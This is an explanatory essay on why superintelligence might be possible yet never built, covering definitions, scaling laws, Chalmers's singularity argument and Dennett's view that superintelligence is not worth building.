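# Limits on superintelligence in practice: why a possible capability may never be realised

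## What it means for superintelligence to be possible but never built

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual tasks, from proving theorems to negotiating a treaty. Nobody has built one. Many people accept that such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that no law of physics or logic rules it out, but doubt that it will ever exist. They expect some practical limit to prevent it. It might cost too much or be too hard to engineer, buyers might not want it, or governments might decide against it.

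### What counts as superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, a process now known as recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018).

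The phrase "virtually all" excludes a lot of impressive software. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that far outdoes people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold both qualify. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required superiority in scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because a single person still beats them at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

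Human-level AI is a system that matches capable people across most intellectual tasks. Most writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define AGI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people have only some of the abilities a fully general system would have, and so treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

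Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how much they require. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom sets a much lower bar. Someone could doubt that a machine will ever outdo a whole research field but accept that one could outdo every individual scientist, so it helps to check which of these a sceptic is denying.

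### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. One of these, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces his example of a mind sped up a million times, which would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which becomes just under nine hours at that speed.) To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. One drawback is that the world outside would not speed up with the mind.

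A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. It does best on work that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes, compares it with a single sped-up mind on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side may finish only a bit sooner than one.

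A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals. More time would not help a chimpanzee with algebra, for example. He thought a system of any one form could eventually develop the others, so the forms differ in what they can do directly and much less in what they can bring about in the end.

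Quality may not be separate from speed. In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor points out that a person with pen and paper can slowly carry out the steps of any computer program, and so can in principle solve anything a computer can. That seems right, but at one step a second, a program of a trillion steps would take a person more than 30,000 years. "Quality" is therefore a reasonable name for what no human could do in a lifetime, even if a human could do it in principle.

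The distinction between speed, numbers and quality affects which objections apply. A shortage of chips would most directly limit how fast machines could think and how many could run. A ceiling on intelligence near the human level would rule out machines qualitatively smarter than people, but it might still allow machines that were very fast or very numerous.

### From possible to built

People who say that superintelligence is possible may mean any of four things:

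- No law of nature forbids it.
- Engineers could make it.
- Someone would find it worth making.
- Someone will make it.

Tall buildings show three different reasons why something possible may not get built. A 300-metre office tower was physically possible in the year 1200, but masons could not have built one without structural steel and lifts. Engineers could probably build a mile-high tower today. Frank Lloyd Wright drew one in 1956, and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai is already more than half that height. But the taller a building gets, the more of each floor its lifts and structure take up, and so far nobody has paid for a mile-high one. In central Washington, a thirty-storey office block would be easy to build and probably easy to let, but a federal law of 1910 caps the height of buildings in the city. Developers build their towers across the river in Virginia, where the law doesn't apply.

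The easiest claim to defend about superintelligence is that no physical or mathematical law forbids it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is confident of only two things no machine can do: break the laws of physics, and compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can compute. As far as anyone knows, people can't do these things either, so neither limit prevents a machine from outdoing people. Fox also recalls past assurances that no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat a top professional at the board game Go, both of which machines later did. These failures are a reason to doubt confident uses of "never", but a weak one, because people remember the failed predictions of this kind better than the ones that have held up.

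Even a superintelligence would have limits. Genewein and colleagues describe it as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and don't assume that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will. Proof that machines will never do such things therefore has no bearing on whether they will surpass us.

Even if physics allows superintelligence, separate arguments are needed to show that it will be built. Writing about computer hardware in 1998, Bostrom noted that a study of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even if they do, it cannot show when.

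### How present systems learn and run

Disputes about cost and engineering usually concern large neural networks, the kind of machine behind today's leading AI systems. These networks are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training program measures how far those probabilities were from the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the network further on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass a test, adjusting the parameters to make successful outputs more likely.

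Inference means running the network after training, to answer questions or carry out work. Both stages use compute, or calculation, which engineers count in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and inference takes about two. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating each token of an answer takes about 2 × 10¹¹. The developers could generate some thirty trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Use could reach that total, because a system working on a hard problem may write a very long chain of reasoning before it answers, or run as many copies in parallel, and a popular service has millions of users. Developers who can afford to train a system may therefore still find it expensive to run.

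A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a network's prediction error to the compute, data and number of parameters that went into training it. For compute alone, a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error and C the compute. E is the error that would remain however much compute went in, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. Researchers find E, A and α by fitting the curve to a series of smaller training runs. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The curve falls steadily, and each further step down costs far more than the last.

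People who agree on every measured point of such a curve can still disagree about how much ability a given drop in error brings. Genewein and colleagues find that scaling laws have predicted improvement well over a limited range, though the simple versions break down in some cases. They also estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, from better hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), which multiply to a little over eleven. If each equal step in ability needs another tenfold increase in effective compute, even that growth yields only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially.

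### "Never" and "not soon"

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The century ended without one. His timing was wrong, which may be some evidence that the problem is harder than clever people tend to think, but it is very little evidence that nobody will ever succeed. Bostrom's 1998 paper argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and the same reasoning will apply if 2034 arrives without it.

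In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the claim that superintelligence is centuries away separately from the claim that some advance is impossible. They reject both as grounds for complacency, but the distinction is useful whether or not they are right. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2300 still expects it to be built, so a late forecast supports a practical limit only if it comes with a reason why the obstacle will still be there at that date.

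A rough way to tell whether an obstacle would prevent superintelligence or only delay it is to imagine giving engineers another thousand years. Some objections, such as that present chips are too slow or that nobody yet knows the right method, would mostly lose their force. The extra time may hardly help if the work needed to build a mind grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and it won't help at all if there is nothing much above human intelligence to reach. Cost is an intermediate case, because prices fall, though perhaps never below what a superintelligence is worth to a buyer. The test is harder to apply to a decision not to build, because each generation would have to make that decision again. A ban that lapsed after fifty years would only have delayed superintelligence.

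### The positions

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Google and OpenAI that month. Genewein and colleagues credit recent systems with a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as human-level AI.

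People who expect superintelligence to follow from human-level AI see no reason for progress to stop at our level. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought superintelligence was possible but not worth building, like a bridge across the Atlantic. Other sceptics expect chips, electricity or money to run out before anyone builds it. A more theoretical objection is that building a mind is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but requires resources that grow too fast for anyone to supply. Some suspect that intelligence has a ceiling not far above the best human minds, which raises the question of how to measure intelligence formally. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what bounds there might be. Others think we could build superintelligence and find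 buyers for it, but will decide not to build it.

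## The case that superintelligence will follow from human-level AI

People who expect superintelligence usually start from the human brain, which weighs about a kilo and a half, runs on food and, as far as biologists can tell, consists of ordinary matter obeying ordinary physical laws. At least one physical system can therefore produce general intelligence at the human level, and nobody has found a reason why it should be the only one. The brain is an existence proof, as birds were for heavier-than-air flight, but it doesn't show how to build such a system, what it would cost, or whether anything better is possible.

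The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, built a step-by-step argument on this starting point. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a good deal more than Bostrom's definition asks for. The argument then runs:

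1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. In an article for the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had left his three levels undefined in a talk and had hedged every step with "absent defeaters". In the written paper, Chalmers defines the levels and deliberately keeps the definition of defeaters narrow, because the conclusion would be empty if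 the word covered anything that might prevent superintelligence. But the argument still concludes only that superintelligence will come if no defeater prevents it, which matters to anyone who wants a forecast.

### Equivalence: from brains to machines

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that we will eventually be able to simulate those parts. A simulation that behaves like a person would be human-level AI.

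Philosophers have attacked each of these steps. Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do. He attributes this to quantum processes in the brain, but if a brain can use those, an artificial device presumably could too. John Searle argued that a simulation might behave correctly without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. That seems fair, since a machine that outperformed every scientist would matter whatever went on inside it. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain relies partly on something nonphysical that engineers could not reproduce. He finds little evidence for this but doesn't rule it out.

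His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on such a planet, so our existence is weak evidence about the difficulty. Octopuses weaken this objection somewhat, because they evolved a fair amount of intelligence separately from us. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise. He allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for a body and surroundings, but admitted that these were rough guesses.

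Developers used neither route to build today's leading systems, which they trained largely on human writing. If that approach stalls below the human level, copying the brain will remain an option. It is therefore hard to rule out human-level AI entirely, though easy to argue that it will arrive later.

### Extension and amplification

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as he points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of someone's brain need not be more intelligent. Emulation is his best argument for the first premise, but it gives little support to the extension premise, so he has to add that emulated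 researchers on fast hardware could look for a better method.

Machine learning fits the premise more naturally, because developers can change the learning algorithm or train for longer. "Easily" may be too strong, since scaling laws imply that each further improvement takes much more compute and data. Still, the premise requires only a modest step, from an average person to slightly beyond the best one. A sceptic who rejects it has to claim that improvement stops at almost exactly human level. That would be a strange coincidence for most methods, though less strange for a system that learns by imitating human writing. Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids this worry, because a proof can be correct even if no person could have written it.

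Amplification is Good's idea that better designers build better designers. Let G be a system's intelligence, AI₀ the human designers and AI₁ the first machine that surpasses them, and let δ be the ratio of the second's intelligence to the first's. If every later generation improves on its maker by at least the same ratio, then

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

If each generation of AI is ten per cent more intelligent than the last (δ = 1.1), intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. This calculation assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

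He also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. G could be any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of it, such as programming. The argument then needs only a link between G and some ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be loose, so long as enough extra G always brings some extra H.

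### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles stop the ability to design better systems from being used to improve itself. Correlation obstacles let that ability grow without the other abilities people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which are either situational (bad circumstances) or motivational (a lack of desire to go ahead, or a desire to prevent it).

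| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Objection of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits in intelligence space | There is little above us to reach | Intelligence has a ceiling close to the human level |
| Structural: failure of takeoff | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | Building a mind is computationally intractable |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation improves by less than the last | AI research gets harder faster than AI researchers get better |
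| Correlation | Design ability grows and other abilities don't | Machines excel only where someone can score their performance |
| Manifestation: situational defeater | Circumstances prevent the work | Chips, power or money run out |
| Manifestation: motivational defeater | People who could build it don't | It isn't worth building, human minds are cheaper, or governments ban it |

Some objections fit more than one category. If building a mind is intractable, people may never reach even human-level AI, so this objection counts against the first premise as well as takeoff. A shortage of resources can count either as bad circumstances or as proof that the capacity was never there, and Chalmers says in a footnote that the line is blurry. A lack of funding is a situational defeater if a developer cannot raise the money, but a motivational one if the developer has the money and prefers to spend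 it elsewhere.

Dennett's objection that superintelligence isn't worth building is compatible with the argument. In a 2019 debate, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening remarks. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and adds that machines more intelligent than us might also decline to build their successors. He worries less about resources. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+, though he gives no figures.

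### Whether people are near a maximum

People who expect superintelligence think intelligence can go far beyond the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, calls that level "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker" left by evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving offspring, so an ancestor who was good at abstract reasoning but needed more food, or took longer to grow up, could easily have left fewer descendants than a less intelligent neighbour.

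The recent start of civilisation is another reason to think intelligence can exceed ours. People began to farm and build cities only about ten thousand years ago, which is very little time for brains to evolve, so we are probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed to produce a civilisation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, a critic of the singularity argument, agreed that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if it were even close. Both judgements seem reasonable, but neither indicates how much further intelligence can go.

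In the comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *Is superintelligence possible?*, a reader argued that it would be a massive coincidence if the largest useful brain were about the size that fits through the birth canal. If childbirth limited the size of our brains, larger ones might well have been better. The blogger replied that human heads do much of their growing after birth, and that elephants and whales have bigger brains than ours without being correspondingly more intelligent.

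He is right about growth after birth. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, put the newborn's brain at 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, against an average of 43 per cent in other primates. The pelvis therefore puts no direct cap on the adult brain, but it does make growth riskier. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, say that a canal that is too narrow obstructs labour, while a wider one raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders. They defend the view that human birth reflects a compromise between such pressures. Being born early and helpless may be part of the same compromise.

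But in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) found that although humans have the tightest fit between newborn head and birth canal of any ape, a squirrel monkey's head at birth is larger than the canal. Evolution evidently tolerates a very tight fit in some species, so ours doesn't prove that birth stopped our brains from growing. The mother's food supply also looks like a doubtful limit, at least during pregnancy, though feeding the adult brain is a separate matter. Cordey and colleagues pooled 12 studies of 303 women, and in a third of the studies the women's energy use exceeded the supposed ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate.

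The comparison with larger animals is weaker than it looks, because a heavy brain need not have many neurons in its cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours and has 257 billion neurons, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has 16 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, based on dissolving half of one whale's brain and counting the cell nuclei. An earlier estimate from thin slices was 12.8 billion.

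Researchers still disagree about how many cortical neurons whales have. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons in the neocortex (most of the cortex) as a human. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect only about 3 billion, but they have recounted a minke whale, not a pilot whale. If the higher figure is right, even a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-like intelligence. But elephants and whales are not a test of what a bigger human cortex could do if the lower figure is right.

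Neurons also limit intelligence. Signals take more than a hundred times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a bee's, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, and a related article, *The Physical Limits to Genius*, suggests that adding neurons or speeding them up would soon stop helping. Human brains may therefore be close to the best that primate biology can manage. This does little to weaken the case for superintelligence, because a machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or use neurons. Machines would face other trade-offs, and SelfAwarePatterns suggests that hardware with a brain's capacity and low energy use might also have to be slow. But it would be surprising if the best compromise for a machine happened to produce human-level intelligence.

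### Copies and speed

A machine could have large advantages over people without being any wiser than they are. The simplest is that it can be copied. It takes over twenty years to raise and train an engineer, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A trained network is a file, so running a second copy requires only more hardware.

That hardware would already exist. Training the network of 100 billion parameters described earlier took as much compute as the network would need to generate thirty trillion tokens. A person talking without a break produces perhaps four tokens a second, or about 29 million in a working year of 2,000 hours. The compute used for training could therefore produce as many tokens as a million people talking for a working year. Token counts are a poor measure of thought, and a hard problem may take a great many tokens. Even so, whoever trains the first human-level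 system will probably have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies.

Copies could also share what they learn more directly than people, who have to explain things to each other. They can read and write the same stored notes, and because their parameters are identical, developers can in principle teach one copy something and send the change to the rest as a file. Working in parallel has limits, though. If a twentieth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than twenty times faster than one could. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking each other's work would catch far fewer mistakes than a thousand independent reviewers.

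Faster thinking helps with work that has to be done in sequence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that a dog that thinks faster is still a dog and won't learn to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that brain emulation undermines the comparison, because engineers would be speeding up a human mind. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. That would mean thinking some 160 million times faster than a person, but even a ten-thousandfold speed-up would reduce the five years to under four and a half hours. However, the Manhattan Project also had to enrich uranium, and faster-thinking physicists would not have made the factories run faster.

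*Plenty of Room Above Us* adds that designers could build machines to reason rationally from the start, and that machines can inspect and edit their own workings. These advantages are less certain, because current systems learn from human text, including its mistakes. Their parameters are easy to read and change, but researchers understand only a small part of what those parameters do.

### The weakest premise

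Amplification is the weakest of the three premises. The human brain is a working example for equivalence, and extension requires only one modest step. Amplification requires a long run of steps, each proportionally at least as large as the one before, and there is little evidence for it. Chalmers says the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

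His own argument for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing differed only somewhat from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. This isn't very convincing, because the thesis is about the intelligence of what a designer makes, and Turing's computer, though a great invention, was not more intelligent than Turing.

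Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, partly because pupils' brains can only take in so much. Good's reasoning has the same form as the teacher's, so although machine designers may escape that particular limit, they need evidence that they do.

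Walsh, whom *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes, points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a bounded amount. If the first generation gains ten per cent, the next five, the next two and a half and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers's definitions exclude such a series by setting a minimum gain for each generation, but this leaves open whether machines can keep making gains of that size.

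AI systems may not have to keep designing proportionally better successors for very long. Chalmers notes that proportionality need only hold for one type of system and over a limited range. At ten per cent a generation, intelligence doubles in eight generations and grows a hundredfold in 49, so a case for an advance smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person can rest on a much weaker thesis. Gains from copying systems or running them faster don't depend on proportionality. If human-level systems are cheap enough to run in large numbers, they could outperform any human research team even if no machine ever designed a better one.

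## The case that it is possible but not worth building

Dennett doubted that anyone would ever have a good enough reason to build a superintelligence. He made this case in a debate with Chalmers at Pioneer Works in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019. John Brockman, who moderated, published the transcript on his website, Edge, on 10 April.

Chalmers said that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and that machines designing machines could explore far more of it. He didn't expect superintelligence within fifty years. Dennett replied that many possible things never happen. He said nobody will bridge the Atlantic, even in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought many imagined AI projects were equally pointless, and that some would cause more problems than they solved.

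### Tools and colleagues

Dennett didn't set out his argument in steps, but his remarks in the transcript that Brockman published come to roughly this:

1. Some possible things never get built, because they would cost more than they are worth.
2. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, namely people, and they are "quite wonderful".
3. Artificial conscious agents would be worse than people and very costly to make.
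4. Intelligent tools can do whatever else we want from machines.
5. So artificial conscious agents are not worth building, and we won't see them.

Dennett used "colleague" to mean someone who can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision. He thought AI was nowhere near that, and that we should want tools instead. Chalmers illustrated such a tool with Google Maps, an example he took from Dennett's writing. The software suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

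*Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), the Wired version of Dennett's chapter in Brockman's book *Possible Minds*, explains why a machine would make a poor colleague. Dennett recalls asking his students for the specifications of a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a robot would have almost nothing to lose. Prison would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. With no penalty to fear, it could not make a credible promise. Dennett therefore wanted machines to be more like oracles, with no conscience, no fear of death and no feelings to hurt.

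The contract problem is a good reason not to give machines legal responsibility, but a weak reason to expect that nobody will build them. A company can't go to prison either, yet people sign contracts with companies because a court can seize a company's assets. A court could also seize money that belonged to an artificial agent. More simply, the agent's owner could sign the contract. If a driverless lorry crashes, the victims can sue the firm that runs it, even if the lorry itself can't be held responsible.

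The bridge is also a poor comparison. A bridge that stops in mid-ocean carries no traffic, so someone would have to pay for all of it before earning anything. AI developers can sell each system they make along the way, so nobody has to decide to pay for a superintelligence all at once. Each buyer only has to want something a little better than the last version. A plentiful supply of people doesn't prove that machines are unnecessary either. Horses were plentiful in 1900, and machines still replaced them. Whether employers keep choosing people over machines depends on what machine work costs.

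### From too expensive to too dangerous

Dennett had been making versions of this argument for decades, though his reasons changed. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994), he wrote that conscious robots would probably always "simply cost too much to make". He called his doubts economic, not theoretical. He pointed out that nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder atom by atom, even though it is only an assembly of atoms. If a conscious robot needed all the complexity of a human body, building one could take the planet's entire engineering resources for millennia.

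He also saw a flaw in this argument, which is that engineers can often replace a complicated natural part with a much simpler one, as they have with heart valves. A conscious robot might therefore not need anything like the body's full complexity. He was helping a team at MIT build Cog, a humanoid robot that would learn from experience through a long artificial infancy. Because Cog was a research project, nobody had to justify it by comparing its price with a person's wages. Scientific curiosity can be enough reason to build a machine, at least while the machine is fairly cheap.

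Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* put less weight on cost. NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017) explains one of its main ideas, that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing had in a way both discovered that competence doesn't require comprehension. Philosophy Break quotes the last chapter, where Dennett says he isn't worried about humanity creating "a race of super-intelligent agents". In an interview about the book, quoted in Afflictor's *He Argues Humans Have Always Been Largely Robotic*, he accepted that superintelligence was logically possible but called it a "pernicious fantasy". He thought it distracted people from a more pressing problem, their habit of overestimating how much machines understand.

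At the 2019 debate he added that people could become dangerously dependent on machines well short of superintelligence. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation forget how to read a map, and he feared that people would lose more important skills in the same way. He also worried that they would hand over major decisions to tools that could not take responsibility for them. As a remedy, he proposes in his chapter that operators of powerful AI systems should need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and that manufacturers should face heavy penalties for overlooking flaws.

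Dennett's 2023 essay in The Atlantic went further, warning about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces passages in which he calls them the most dangerous artefacts in history and says anyone can now make them. He wanted to outlaw making them or passing them along. He proposed a watermark like the one that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. Splice Today's *i am the most dangerous artifact in human history* criticises the essay for not making clear exactly what he wanted to punish, or whether ChatGPT would count.

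A counterfeit person only seems to be a person, so the essay doesn't contradict Dennett's claim that nobody will build a real artificial one. But it weakens his original reason. A law is unnecessary against something nobody thinks is worth building, such as a bridge across the Atlantic. If only the threat of prison would stop people from making humanlike machines, some people must think those machines are worth making. At the debate, Dennett had already said that care of the elderly would be the major market for AI and that old people would want a companion. He disliked that prospect but didn't deny the demand. By then his case depended largely on whether people would restrain themselves.

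### Taking people out of the loop

Chalmers called Dennett's vision beautiful but doubted it was realistic, because there would be strong incentives to let machines act on their own advice. His first example was Tesla's cars, which for a long time only showed the driver a route, until a new button let them follow it themselves on motorways. He expected armies to make the same change. An AI system might begin by advising a soldier on targets, but in a serious war, an army whose weapons waited for slow human decisions would be at a disadvantage. He saw similar pressures in stock trading and science.

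Dennett answered that the real issue was how much autonomy we want machines to have. If market pressure did make fully autonomous AI inevitable, he said, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". This gives us reason to fear Chalmers's prediction without showing that it is false. When an audience member later asked about regulation, Chalmers recalled asking people at West Point, the American military academy, whether superintelligence should be prevented. They said no, adding that an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

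The pressure Chalmers describes is probably strongest where speed decides who wins and mistakes are tolerable. It is weaker where someone has to answer for each decision. Dennett asked the audience whether they would choose a trial by jury, by judge or by AI, and many defendants would presumably still want a human to decide. But a person can take part in a decision without having much influence on it. Someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations an hour has 3.6 seconds for each and will probably accept nearly all of them.

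A machine that acts alone may still be a tool, though. SelfAwarePatterns makes this objection to Chalmers, who seemed to assume that a tool gives advice and leaves the action to a person. A driverless car acts by itself but is no more responsible for its journey than an ordinary car. Dennett could accept that commerce and war will lead to autonomous machines and still deny that these will be colleagues. This would preserve his prediction, but the prediction would not rule out superintelligent tools that act without supervision.

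### Competent but not conscious

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had sent a question to the debate. He wrote that Dennett seemed to divide AI systems into conscious entities and tools, and asked whether there was a middle ground of programs that pursue goals in the real world and could be arbitrarily competent without being conscious. He also asked whether consciousness would creep in as such programs became more general.

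Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. He thought human consciousness depended on being able to examine one's own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. A program could reason about causes and test hypotheses without doing this. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he added that giving a robot consciousness would make it more anxious but no more intelligent. If he is right, a developer interested only in performance would have no reason to try to make a system conscious.

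Once Dennett grants this, his argument no longer rules out superintelligence. The usual definition of superintelligence concerns performance, and *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft book chapter, quotes a passage in which Bostrom expressly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Already having more than enough conscious people is a reason not to manufacture more, but it doesn't count against building a machine that designs drugs better than any chemist. Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension even makes such a machine more plausible.

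Near the end of the evening, Dennett was asked whether a superintelligence could be intelligent without thinking. He said that when neither training nor evolution has prepared a really intelligent being for a problem, it knows to think about it, and that this requires the same kind of recursion he had associated with consciousness. If he was right, a machine that outdid the best people on new problems would be conscious by his standard, and his objections to conscious agents would apply to it. That might rescue the argument, but it is hard to reconcile with his answer to Russell, unless that answer covered only familiar kinds of problem.

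According to *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, Dennett argued in a 2024 essay that nobody can create humanlike intelligence without a high degree of autonomy. The draft chapter extends this argument to superintelligence. To solve problems people can't, a system would need to set its own goals and seek out its own information. A superintelligent oracle that only answered questions would then be impossible, and Dennett's fears about losing control would apply to any superintelligence, conscious or not. But if he was right about autonomy, he was wrong that tools can give us everything else we want, and people who want the hardest problems solved would have a reason to build autonomous machines.

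Dennett's own theory of mind also blurs the line between tools and agents. He held that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them, which he called taking the intentional stance, helps to predict what it does. After the Atlantic essay, a commenter on Daily Nous asked what Dennett could say to people who find it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Another replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs and goals with being a person. That seems right, so he could consistently call for a ban on counterfeit people, and a machine could pursue goals very effectively without being the kind of colleague he thought we didn't need.

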